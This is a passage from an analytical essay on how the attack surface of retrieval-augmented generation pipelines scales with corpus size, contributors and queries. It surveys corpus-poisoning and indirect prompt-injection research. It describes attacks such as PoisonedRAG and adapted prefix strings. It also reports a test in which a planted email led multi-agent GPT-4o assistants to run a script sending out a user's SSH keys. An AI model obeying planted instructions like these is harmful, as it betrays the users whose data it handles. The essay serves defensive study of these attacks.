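# How the attack surface of retrieval pipelines grows with corpus size and user contributions

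## How a retrieval pipeline works and how its injection points are counted

A retrieval pipeline is software that collects documents, indexes them, searches them when somebody asks a question, and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) traces it to Meta AI in 2020. Without retrieval, a language model has only its training to draw on, so its information goes out of date and its answers sometimes contain made-up facts. Supplying outside documents with each question is meant to help with both problems.

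A pipeline's corpus is everything it can search, whether that is a fixed store of company files or the live web. Anyone who can write into the corpus may be able to influence the model without direct access to it. Text that an attacker puts there for this purpose is called planted text. An outsider has almost nowhere to plant text in a corpus of a thousand handbook pages, all written by staff, but has many places in one that takes in customer emails, forum posts and reviews, and gains more every day. However large the corpus is, the model receives only a few passages per question, so the number of places to write is a poor measure of the risk on any given query.

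### One question, from document to answer

Suppose a customer asks the help assistant on a software company's website whether she can get a refund on an annual plan she cancelled in the third month.

The pipeline did most of its work before she typed anything. It collected the company's help articles, its old support tickets and the public comments under the articles. A parser then turned each item into plain text, discarding page layout and extracting words from attached files. Because search works better on short passages than on whole documents, the pipeline cut the text into chunks. For file_search, a tool developers use to build assistants of this kind, OpenAI documented a default chunk size of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an overlap of 400. With these settings, a new chunk starts every 400 tokens, so a sentence in the middle of a long article normally appears in two chunks.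 Chunks are the simplest example of a derived copy, which is anything the pipeline makes from a document and stores.

An embedding model then converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. OpenAI's default was 256 numbers per chunk. The model is trained to give passages on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores these vectors for searching.

When the customer asks her question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the pipeline compares it with the vector *d* of each chunk. The common measure is cosine similarity:

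cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk about refunds at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the same question and a chunk about passwords at (1, 0) score 0.6. The pipeline sorts the chunks by score and keeps the *k* highest, called the top-*k*.

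The pipeline retrieves the *k* highest-scoring chunks for a query. If *k* is 10 and the tenth-best clean chunk scores 0.71, a planted chunk has to score more than 0.71 to be retrieved. That threshold is the corpus competition level for the query.

Real pipelines add steps. OpenAI's tool ran a keyword search alongside the vector search, rewrote the user's question to suit the search engine, and broke complicated questions into several searches that ran in parallel. It also reranked the results. A reranker is a second scoring step, usually slower and more thorough, that scores only the candidates the search has found. By default, the tool passed at most 20 chunks to the model, or 16,000 tokens at the default chunk size.

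The remaining step is context assembly, which involves choosing which passages to include, ordering them, and cutting them to fit the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) consider this step an underexplored place to attack. A long planted passage can use up the space and push out legitimate evidence. Each document may look harmless on its own, because the harm comes from how the documents interact with the rule for packing them into the window.

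The finished prompt contains the company's instructions, the customer's question and perhaps ten passages selected from several hundred thousand. The model reads it and answers that refunds on annual plans are available for 30 days.

### Instructions, false facts and two conditions

Attackers can get instructions into a language model in two ways. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat box. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text containing instructions in the corpus. The pipeline later retrieves that text for another user's question, without that user knowing, and the model may follow the instructions. Palanisamy and colleagues point out that the pipeline inserts documents into the prompt automatically and that the model may treat them as trusted context.

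Planted text need not contain instructions. A comment under a help article could falsely state that the company refunds annual plans for 90 days. A model that repeats the claim is working as intended, since it answers from the text it was given. This case falls under the broader term corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering corpus text, with or without instructions, to change what the pipeline retrieves or what the model answers.

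The distinction matters because a filter that looks for commands inside documents will miss a false sentence about refunds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that detecting prompt injections or training the model to behave well can limit the harm once text has reached the model, but that neither by itself prevents corpus poisoning. Both kinds of planted text also stay in the corpus, available to every later query, until someone finds and removes them, whereas an attack typed into a chat box normally has to be typed again for the next victim.

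Whatever it contains, planted text has to meet a retrieval condition and an influence condition. The pipeline must return it for some question, and having been read, it must change what the model writes or does. Xu and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack, in just these terms: its passages are "both retrievable and answer-directing". For a single query the arithmetic is

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(influence | exposure)

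where exposure is the event that the pipeline returns the planted text to the model. Take a comment that turns up for 2% of refund questions and sways the model half the time when it does. It succeeds on 1% of refund questions.

Splitting the probability this way helps in interpreting experiments. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their aim. If an experimenter pastes the planted text straight into the prompt, the exposure term is fixed at one, so the result cannot show the effect of corpus size. Adding the text to a store of a few hundred documents does measure exposure, but the text has few other documents to compete with. Xu and colleagues warn that success rates do not rank the attacks even across studies that test the whole pipeline, because the targets, the attacker's access and the number of planted passages all differ.

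### What "attack surface" means, and what a corpus does to it

The term attack surface developed in work on operating systems. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting attack opportunities instead of bugs. They tested the method on seven versions of Windows, using twenty kinds of opportunity, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest surface, and the results were consistent with the versions' observed susceptibility to worms like Code Red. But the researchers relied on their own knowledge of Windows to choose and weight the opportunities. When Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata later applied the method to Linux, they found no systematic way to assign weights and weighted every kind of opportunity equally.

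*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines a system's attack surface without depending on an expert's list. It uses a triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. *M* is the set of entry and exit points, the routines through which data comes in or goes out. *C* is the set of channels, such as network sockets, by which an outsider connects. *I* is the set of untrusted data items, which are persistent data such as files, cookies and database records that the outsider and the system share, and that the system reads from or writes to directly.

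One system has a larger surface than another if its three sets contain everything in the other's and at least one more item. Manadhata and Wing prove that, with everything else equal, the larger surface permits strictly more potential attacks. This is because an attacker can do anything to the larger system that he could do to the smaller one, and the extra resource allows at least one sequence of actions that was impossible before. A "potential attack" here is any sequence of actions, harmful or not, in which data crosses the system's border.

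A document in a corpus fits the definition of an untrusted data item well, because an outsider writes it and the system reads it later. A mail server, one of the cases in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007), has a modest number of configuration files, which are untrusted data items. The help assistant has hundreds of thousands of documents, and its customers add more all day while the code stays the same. *I* therefore grows, but *M* and *C* do not change. As long as nobody deletes anything, the theorem applies from one day to the next, and the number of potential attacks against the assistant increases each day.

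Nobody could list every injection point in a system that reads the live web. In a post about hardening its Atlas browser against prompt injection, OpenAI wrote that a browser agent may encounter untrusted instructions across an "effectively unbounded surface area", including emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages.

Manadhata and colleagues call simply counting resources naive and misleading, because some resources are far more useful to an attacker than others. They instead weight each resource by its damage potential divided by the effort needed to access it, and then add up the weights. For a data item, damage potential depends on the item's type (a file, unlike a registry entry, can hold executable code), and effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs. They add that a large measurement suggests that any vulnerabilities will be easier to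 exploit and will do more damage, but does not imply that there are many of them.

Those weights do little to distinguish the documents in a corpus. Every support ticket is the same type of object, and every customer needs the same access rights to write one, so each ticket gets the same weight and the total rises in proportion to the count. Tickets differ in whether the pipeline will ever fetch them, but the metric has no term for that. Such a term was unnecessary for ordinary software, because a second configuration file does not make the first any harder to exploit. Documents in a corpus, however, compete for *k* places, so each new clean document about refunds may push a planted one out. Growth therefore adds potential attacks but may also make each of them less likely to work.

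The places where an attacker can write to a retrieval pipeline are its entry points. The software-security definition of attack surface also covers exit points, the ways data leaves. In a retrieval pipeline, data leaves through the answers, and attackers can use them to extract private documents, often just by asking well-chosen questions.

### Where published attacks enter

In 2026, two groups sorted the research literature by the part of the pipeline that each attack uses. Xu and colleagues selected 135 studies made public between May 2020 and April 2026, 64 of them mainly about attacks, and laid out four attack surfaces in pipeline order. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker poisons the corpus before retrieval. Five cover interference with the query, the ranking or the search model at retrieval time, one covers exploitation of the retrieved context itself, and 16 cover extraction of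 private knowledge from the corpus. Excluding the extraction papers, 42 of the remaining 48 describe attacks that begin with someone writing into the corpus.

Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) divide the pipeline more finely in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They use "meta-model" to mean a template that sets out what kinds of things a security model contains and how they connect. They fill in theirs with 38 attacks drawn from 43 publications, on a pipeline of 11 modules. Together, the modules expose 8 surfaces: documents, queries, retrieval, generation, conversation memory, knowledge graphs, non-text content such as images, and the orchestration of agents. Document ingestion has by far the most attacks, with 16 of the 38 (42%), and 14 of those are poisoning attacks.

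This scheme also has two trust boundaries: an outer one where external documents enter and stay in storage, and an inner one where retrieved passages are added to the model's prompt. Parsing and vector indexing happen between them and have no attack surface of their own in this scheme, though an attacker can reach them through a document inserted earlier.

Both groups find attacks concentrated at the point where documents come in, but they count different things, and part of the concentration comes from how attacks are classified. Xu and colleagues count papers, while Nouyep and colleagues count distinct attacks. Xu and colleagues also classify each paper by the first point where the attacker acts, so an attack that plants a command in a document belongs to the corpus surface even though the command does its damage after retrieval. This leaves only one paper on the retrieved-context surface,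 the 2023 work that established indirect prompt injection. Several others that plant jailbreaks, commands or refusal triggers are assigned to the corpus surface. Nouyep and colleagues place indirect injection at the generation stage, so the two schemes could classify the same planted sentence differently.

The percentages reflect what researchers chose to write about, not attacks on working systems. Nouyep and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have shaped their catalogue, that a single person extracted its entries, and that nobody has yet validated it on a production deployment. The direction of the finding is still plausible, because an outsider can write a document with an ordinary account, while tampering with an embedding model usually requires access to internal systems.

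The attack surface depends a good deal on who may contribute documents. Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue lists 41 risks and lets users describe a deployment to see which apply. The description includes whether documents come from internal, authenticated or open sources. Internal sources make four poisoning risks less likely, but open sources do not. An online shop's image-and-text search with open ingestion, a public network connection, conversation memory and a cloud-hosted model faces 40 of the 41 risks.

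### Counting the places to write

Both schemes count kinds of place. Document ingestion is one surface whether the corpus holds a hundred files or a hundred million, so measuring growth takes a finer unit. A writable point is a document, field or signal that someone outside the operator's control can write or change. Their number is

*W* = Σ (*n*ₛ × *f*ₛ) + *G*

where *n*ₛ is the number of items from source *s*, *f*ₛ is the number of fields in each item that outsiders can write, and *G* is the number of shared signals, such as vote totals, that outsiders can move.

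Suppose the help assistant holds 200,000 support tickets, 100,000 public comments and 50,000 help articles. Each ticket has a subject line, a message and an attachment, all from the customer. Staff write the articles, so their text adds nothing to the count, but readers can vote on whether each article was useful.

| Source | Items | Writable by outsiders | Writable points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 200,000 | 3 fields each | 600,000 |
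| Public comments | 100,000 | 1 field each | 100,000 |
| Help articles | 50,000 | 1 vote total each | 50,000 |
| Total | | | 750,000 |

By contrast, the number of passages the model reads for one question is at most *k* times the number of search rounds. With *k* = 10 and one round, the limit is 10. Doubling the number of tickets raises *W* to 1,350,000 but leaves this limit unchanged. Splitting the question into four searches raises the limit to 40, though duplicates and a cap on the final context often keep the actual number lower.

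Reachable points lie between these two numbers. A writable point is reachable if its content would reach the model on at least one plausible query. Vote totals normally drop out here, because they affect which passages the model sees without being text that it reads, and that leaves at most 700,000. The range of questions sets another limit. If customers ask 5,000 really different questions, and each brings up 10 passages, then no more than 50,000 passages are reachable at any one time, and overlap between the questions will reduce that further. (Passages and points do not match one to one. A long message makes several chunks, and a short ticket may fit into one.)

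That limit applies only to the corpus as it stands, because whether a place is reachable depends partly on the text in it. An old ticket about a discontinued product may never be retrieved, but if its author can still edit it, he can rewrite it to be about refunds.

### Why the number of contributors matters

No single outsider can write to all 750,000 injection points, but a customer can write her own tickets, post comments and cast votes. The number of contributors therefore matters separately from the size of the corpus, especially when the corpus includes user-generated content (UGC), which is material that members of the public post or edit.

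Suppose each contributor is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the rest. One contributor is honest with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one malicious contributor is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one attacker is 9.5% with 10,000 contributors, 63% with 100,000, and 99.995% with 1,000,000. The largest system is almost certain to have an attacker even though each of its contributors is no more likely to be one than a contributor to the smallest. Beyond a million contributors, the probability can barely rise, but the expected number of attackers, *n* × *p*, keeps growing, from 10 at a million contributors to 100 at ten million. The amount of malicious text present at a given moment also depends on how often attackers post and how quickly moderators remove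 their posts.

A malicious contributor's attack succeeds only if the text also meets the retrieval and influence conditions. The independence assumption is also weak, and its flaws bias the answer in different directions.

One person can control many accounts. Palanisamy and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one adversary creates many fake participants, and collusion between compromised participants. Their setting is federated systems, where many clients train a shared model, but a public forum has the same weakness. Suppose a million accounts are divided into blocks of 100, and a different person controls each block and is malicious with the same probability of 1 in 100,000. There are then only 10,000 independent chances of an attacker, so the probability of at least one falls from 99.995% to 9.5%. The expected number of malicious accounts is still 10, but each attacker controls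 100 accounts and can use them to post the same false claim in many places or vote for it.

Stolen passwords have a similar effect, because an attacker can take over many honest users' accounts on the same day. *p* may also change with *n*. Attackers have more reason to target an assistant that millions of people consult than one that serves a small office, so the share of malicious contributors could rise as the system becomes popular. A calculation with a fixed *p* would then understate the risk.

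## What corpus growth does to the chance that planted text is retrieved

A larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text, but it also adds texts that compete with the planted text for retrieval, mostly when they cover the same topic. A false comment about refunds competes with other texts about refunds, but hardly at all with a million texts about passwords. In one study, an attack became somewhat less effective when the corpus was enlarged 210-fold with general encyclopedia passages. In another, adding just a few thousand closely relevant texts to a corpus of millions sharply reduced the success of most attacks.

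### The retrieval condition as a threshold

Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference of 2026, introduced the corpus competition level (the score of the *k*-th best clean document) to explain why their attack worked on some questions and failed on others. If *c*ₖ(*q*) is the level for question *q*, a single planted text *p* reaches the top-*k* when

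cos(*q*, *p*) > *c*ₖ(*q*)

The left side depends on the question, the planted text and the embedding model. The rest of the corpus affects only the right side. A new clean document that scores below *c*ₖ leaves the threshold unchanged, while one that scores above it enters the top-*k* and raises the threshold. Because clean documents never lower the threshold, adding more of them never helps the attacker for a fixed planted text and question.

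Suppose the ninth-best and tenth-best clean chunks for the refund question score 0.73 and 0.71, and a planted comment scores 0.72. With *k* = 10, the comment is retrieved in tenth place. If a new help article scores 0.78, it raises the tenth-best clean score to 0.73 and the comment drops out. If the corpus instead gained a million comments about passwords, each scoring 0.30, the planted comment would stay in tenth place.

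An attacker who plants several texts for one question gets one retrieved if the best of them outranks the *k*-th clean document, a second if the second-best outranks the (*k* − 1)-th, and so on. When *k* is 5, planted texts fill all five places only if the weakest of five outranks the best clean document in the corpus.

### How slowly unrelated documents raise the threshold

Unrelated documents do raise the threshold a little, because in a large enough collection some of them will resemble the question by accident. A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose the similarities between a question and *N* unrelated documents are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one draw lands more than *t* standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−*t*²/2) when *t* is large, leaving out a factor that changes slowly. The expected number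 of documents above that point is *N* times as much. The best document sits about where the expected number equals one:

*N* e^(−*t*²/2) = 1, so *t* = √(2 ln *N*)

The highest score among unrelated documents is therefore about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*). For 100,000 documents, √(2 ln *N*) is 4.8. For 21 million it is 5.8. A corpus 210 times larger has raised the bar by one standard deviation. (Restoring the missing factor gives about 4.3 and 5.3, which is lower but leaves the same gap. The fifth-best or tenth-best document sits lower still and climbs at a similar pace.)

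If the similarity scores of unrelated documents have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.07 (both invented figures), the best unrelated document scores about 0.54 in the smaller corpus and 0.61 in the larger one. If ten articles about refunds already score 0.71 or more, the threshold is at least 0.71 in both corpora, and the unrelated documents don't affect it. They determine the threshold only for questions that the corpus barely covers, where a planted text scoring 0.65 is retrieved at either size.

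Real corpora violate the assumptions of this illustration. Near-duplicate documents behave like a single draw, so *N* overstates the effective number of competing documents. Similarities are also not normally distributed, because documents cluster by subject and the relevant ones form a long upper tail. The calculation deliberately leaves out that tail, and this omission matters most, because a corpus that grows across all subjects will also gain documents about refunds, and the threshold can then rise much faster than the formula predicts.

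### Five texts among millions

Researchers often report the size of an attack as a percentage of the corpus. This is the right measure for planted text that is not aimed at a particular question. If such texts make up a share ρ of the corpus and the search ranks them like any other document, the expected number in the top-*k* is *k* × ρ, whatever the size of the corpus. For text aimed at one question, the useful measure is the number of planted texts competing for that question.

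The best-known result in the field shows that planted text can be a tiny share of a corpus and still be retrieved often for the questions it targets. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five texts for each target question to the 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages used with Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that corpus. If retrieval depended only on that percentage, a planted text would appear in the top five results for about one in 107,000 questions.

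The experiment passed five passages to the model, so the five planted texts could take every place. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later checked what the same database returns without an attack. For most of their target questions, only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer. The planted texts therefore faced weak competition from the other passages in the top five and none from the millions ranked lower.

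Later work has reported lower success rates for PoisonedRAG, mostly for reasons unrelated to corpus size. Zhang and colleagues reran the attack with the original code and got 62% on Natural Questions. PaLM 2, the language model in the original experiment, was no longer available, so they used GPT-4o-mini both to write the planted texts and to answer the questions. When the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, success rose to 84%. The planted texts filled nearly all of the top five results in both cases, so the difference came from how effectively the retrieved texts changed the model's answers.

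*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) allowed the attack only one text per question and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, whereas the original study checked for a matching string. The attack succeeded 48.2% of the time. Qian's corpus held 361,000 passages, about a seventh as many as the original, so competition from a larger corpus cannot explain the lower success rate.

### Eleven corpora of different sizes

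PoisonedRAG's planted texts made false claims about the subject of the question, so they already had some similarity to the question. Chang and colleagues tested planted commands that were unrelated to the question. They used 11 document collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. For each collection, they sampled 100 questions, planted one text per question and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

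The search never returned the unmodified command in any collection. Chang and colleagues then used a program to choose a short string of words to put before the command so that the embedding model would place it close to the question. With a ten-token string, the search returned the planted text for 94% of questions on average. The rate was at least 97.8% in eight collections and lower in the other three: 87.6% in TREC-COVID, a set of pandemic research papers; 77.5% in ArguAna, a set of debate arguments; and 74.0% in MS MARCO, a set of 8.8 million passages from the web.

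"Never retrieved" does not apply to all unadapted text, since a false sentence about refunds already resembles a question about refunds. In one of Qian's experiments, the planted document was an ordinary passage on the subject of the question with a false claim added and no further tuning, and it reached the top ten for 38.2% of questions. Producing adapted text requires repeated access to the embedding model, at a cost of 21 to 76 cents per question with commercial models, and the text often fails against a different model. In one pairing, only 10% of the adapted texts were retrieved. Chang and colleagues found success rates of 90% to 100% across eight embedding models, but they tested only one collection of financial questions and searched by vector similarity alone, without the keyword search or reranker that many working pipelines add.

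The paper found no correlation between corpus size and attack success. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was as vulnerable as NFCorpus, a small medical collection. The sizes the paper gives for NFCorpus, SciFact and ArguAna (36,000, 52,000 and 87,000 documents) look wrong. They are about ten times the usual figures, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. Correcting them widens the range of sizes but does not change the argument.

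A more serious difficulty is that eight of the 11 results are close to 100%, which leaves little room for size to show an effect. Chang and colleagues also report a weaker version of the attack, which uses a string of only three tokens and has success rates from 0.4% to 94%. For this version, the rank correlation between collection size and success is about −0.4. The attack tended to work somewhat less often in larger collections, though with 11 data points a correlation of that strength could easily be chance. The trend also has large exceptions. The weaker attack worked on 45.8% of questions in DBPedia, which has 4.6 million documents, but on only 1.8% in ArguAna, one of the smaller collections.

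The competition level fits these results better. On NFCorpus the fifth-best clean document scored about 0.64 on average, and the ten-token attack never failed. On MS MARCO the level averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and about 0.82 where it failed. Some of this is true by definition, since a planted text is retrieved exactly when it beats the level. But the results also show that the clean documents' scores varied enough from question to question to decide many of the outcomes. If the planted texts' scores had varied much more than the clean ones, the level would have been a poor predictor of which attacks succeeded.

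### Retrieved is not the same as obeyed

Chang and colleagues also ran the attack on an email assistant, using one person's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of the bankrupt company's emails. They generated ten questions the owner might ask, such as how a certain kind of deal gets confirmed, and planted one adapted email for each. The planted email reached the top five search results in at least 98% of cases, even though the assistant often reworded the question before searching.

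The outcome depended heavily on how the assistant was built. In the most harmful version of the test, the email was written to make the assistant run a script that would send out the owner's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. A single GPT-4o agent handling the whole task ran the script in 2% to 4% of trials. When the researchers split the work between several GPT-4o agents, the system ran the script in 72% of trials, or 80% if the email also repeated the owner's question. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code saw only a request from another agent it trusted, and never the email behind it. With GPT-4o-mini, the same arrangement of agents ran the script in 36% to 42% of trials.

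Exposure was almost the same throughout, so nearly all of this variation comes from the influence condition. The result shows that one email can do serious damage in a mailbox with many genuine messages on the same subject. It provides little evidence about the effect of growth, because the experiment did not vary mailbox size, and the only stated minimum is 50 sent and received emails.

### Dilution across a 210-fold increase

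Qian does vary corpus size, in a scalability test separate from the main experiments. The test uses the same kind of attack on questions from the same set. The attacker has full access to the search model and tunes one fluent document for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries. Qian placed these documents in corpora of seven sizes, sampled from Wikipedia. In the results below, the hit rate is the share of target questions for which the planted document ranked in the top ten, and manipulation is the share for which the model endorsed the false answer.

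| Clean passages | Planted share | Hit rate | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The planted share of the corpus fell by a factor of about 210, but the hit rate fell by a factor of only 1.16. The number of planted documents aimed at a question again mattered more than the percentage of the corpus that was planted. Each question had exactly one such document in every corpus, and the other 3,451 planted documents were mostly about something else.

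The hit rate falls by about 1.6 percentage points each time the corpus doubles, which is roughly the decline a logarithmic threshold would produce. If that rate continued, the hit rate would reach 50% after another 15 doublings, at around 700 billion passages. This extrapolation is rough because the steps are uneven, with a drop of 3.6 points at the last doubling. The hit rates for the three largest corpora also come from a sample of 1,500 questions, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Still, the results show no sign of a corpus size at which the attack stops working.

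Manipulation fell by 18.3 points, more than the 12.2-point drop in the hit rate. Qian suggests that legitimate passages dilute the planted one even when the search returns it. The difference could also arise because the model reads only the top five passages in the standard setup, while the hit rate covers the top ten. A planted document that slips from third place to eighth still counts as a hit but no longer reaches the model. Top-five hit rates at each corpus size would help to separate the two explanations, but Qian gives that figure only for the 361,000-passage corpus, where it is 76.8%.

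Qian also ran the attack on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages. The hit rate was 81.3%, about the same as for the Wikipedia corpus at 1 million passages, so changing the kind of material made as much difference as about three doublings in corpus size.

### Adding relevant documents

Zhang and colleagues did nearly the opposite experiment, holding the size of the database almost constant and changing how much of it was relevant. Their benchmark covers 13 attacks on five question-answering databases, with 100 target questions for each type of attack. They made two expanded versions of each database, adding 5 texts per target question in the medium version and 30 in the large one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new texts to support the correct answer.

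The expansions are tiny compared with the databases. Natural Questions grew from 2,681,468 passages to 2,681,968 in the medium version and 2,684,468 in the large one, an increase of at most 0.11%. Two of the attacks tested were PoisonedRAG, in the version where the attacker cannot inspect the search model, and CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as out of date and held up best.

| Attack | Database | Original | 5 texts added per question | 30 texts added per question |
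|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Thirty relevant texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 3%. In Qian's experiment, more than 20 million extra passages reduced the manipulation rate from 59.8% to 41.5%. The two drops are not directly comparable because the attacks and scoring differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

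The relevant texts pushed planted texts out of the top five. Zhang and colleagues score retrieval of planted texts from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they fill all five places, and PoisonedRAG's score on Natural Questions fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. The planted texts that were still retrieved also had less effect, because the model read them next to passages giving the right answer. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK had similar retrieval scores (0.48 and 0.40) but very different success rates (11% and 50%). Passing more passages to the model brought in more planted texts but did not make most attacks more successful, because it also brought in more correct passages.

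These conditions were about as favourable to the defender as possible. Every added text was correct and began with the exact wording of the target question, a technique attackers also use to raise similarity. The researchers also knew which questions the attacker had chosen. A corpus that grows naturally gets some documents of this kind, such as pages of frequently asked questions, but it won't get 30 for each attacked question. The experiment shows how strong the effect of relevant documents can be, but it doesn't measure how much of that effect ordinary growth produces.

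This benchmark provides almost no evidence about the effect of corpus size. Qian describes the decline with corpus size as broadly consistent with the benchmark, and the word "expanded" suggests that reading, but the two experiments changed different things.

### Adding background documents

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of unrelated documents. Its attack, also called ToxicRAG, plants one document per question that presents the false answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. The test used five corpora of 1,000 to 100,000 documents from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Every corpus contained the relevant documents for the 100 target questions, and the rest were randomly chosen background documents. Across these corpus sizes, ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of CorruptRAG-AS,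 an earlier attack that uses a fixed template.

This is what one would expect for ToxicRAG if background documents hardly compete with the planted text, but the evidence is weak. Each point on the curve comes from a single run of 100 questions, with no margin of error given, and the largest corpus holds about 2% of the full HotpotQA database. The template attack's results also vary more, which suggests that background documents or chance can matter for some kinds of planted text.

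Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their software counts a retrieval hit when any planted document appears, including one written for a different question. In the main experiments on Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones. Five passages picked at random from such an index would include at least one planted document about 95% of the time, so the reported hit rate of 100% is weak evidence of the attack's quality. On MS MARCO, where the index held 9,139 clean passages, ToxicRAG's hit rate was 66%. Some of that drop must come from the lower share of planted text, since that share affects the hit rate under this way of counting.

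### Does density explain the disagreement?

Mostly, yes. Relevant documents set the threshold, so attacks should fail where the corpus is dense with good matches for the question and succeed where it is sparse, with size playing a minor part. That accounts for the collapse in the benchmark, where density rose and size barely moved. It also fits the pattern across Chang and colleagues' collections, where a small corpus of closely matched arguments resisted the attack better than some encyclopedias with millions of entries. (ArguAna's questions are also unusual, averaging 193 words, and a short string may have trouble imitating a text that long.)

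The cause of the steady decline in Qian is less clear. The sampling was meant to keep the number of relevant passages per question roughly uniform across corpus sizes. If it did, the decline shows the slow effect of unrelated text that the square-root formula describes. But Wikipedia often covers the same fact in several articles, and 21 million passages will include relevant ones that nobody labelled, so some of the decline may come from a higher density of relevant passages. Qian does not report the competition level in each of the seven corpora, which would show how fast the threshold rose, or the number of relevant passages near the top of the ranking, which would show what raised it.

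Density also protects only if the relevant documents are honest and correct. The competition level counts any clean document that scores well, including one that is outdated or that mentions refunds without giving the rule. Such a document can push a planted text out of the top ten, but it doesn't contradict one that stays in. On a public forum, some of the new posts about refunds may be planted, and these raise the score that an honest answer needs to reach the top ten.

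The threshold also describes one planted text and one question, while growth changes the number of attempts. Suppose the corpus and the number of planted texts both grow 210-fold, and each new text targets a different question. On Qian's figures, the hit rate per text falls from 86.4% to 74.2%, so the number of questions with planted text in the top ten rises about 180-fold. The true increase would be smaller, because attackers would eventually run out of separate questions and compete for the same places. But the dilution Qian measured is far too weak to cancel the growth in attempts, and the defender also has a larger corpus to scan.

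New material also spreads unevenly across questions. The help assistant's corpus may gain dozens of good answers about refunds each year but have none about a feature launched this morning. An average level of competition for the whole corpus hides this difference, and an attacker who can choose the question will look for one that few legitimate documents answer.

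## How queries decide which planted text can be reached

Every question has its own top-*k* boundary, so a planted text that scores too low for one question may score high enough for another. The reachable part of a corpus is the union of the results for all the questions that users may ask:

*R* = ⋃ top-*k*(*q*), over every plausible question *q*

*R* can grow without anyone adding a document. If the software company opens its help assistant to resellers, their questions about tax invoices and bulk licences will retrieve old tickets that no customer's question ever retrieved.

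Questions with few good answers are the easiest to attack, but people tend to ask them less often. If 400 customers a day ask about refunds and three ask about a newly launched feature, the model reads a planted text four times a day if it is retrieved for 1% of refund questions, and three times a day if it is retrieved for every question about the new feature.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested how the number of genuine pages on a topic affects research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. The agents had to recommend one of several invented products, and the attacker had planted two pages of favourable test results for one of them. The first round of searches returned the planted results in 40% of runs when the index held 18 genuine pages on that type of product, and in 82% when it held only six. The index was so small that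 three searches returning four pages each could cover nearly everything on the subject, which explains part of the increase.

### When the attacker knows the question

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker gains from knowing what users will ask. The experiments used 300 queries on SciFact, which has 5,183 documents, and 323 queries on NFCorpus, which has 3,633. Each planted document repeated the target query and then added an unrelated instruction from a public benchmark.

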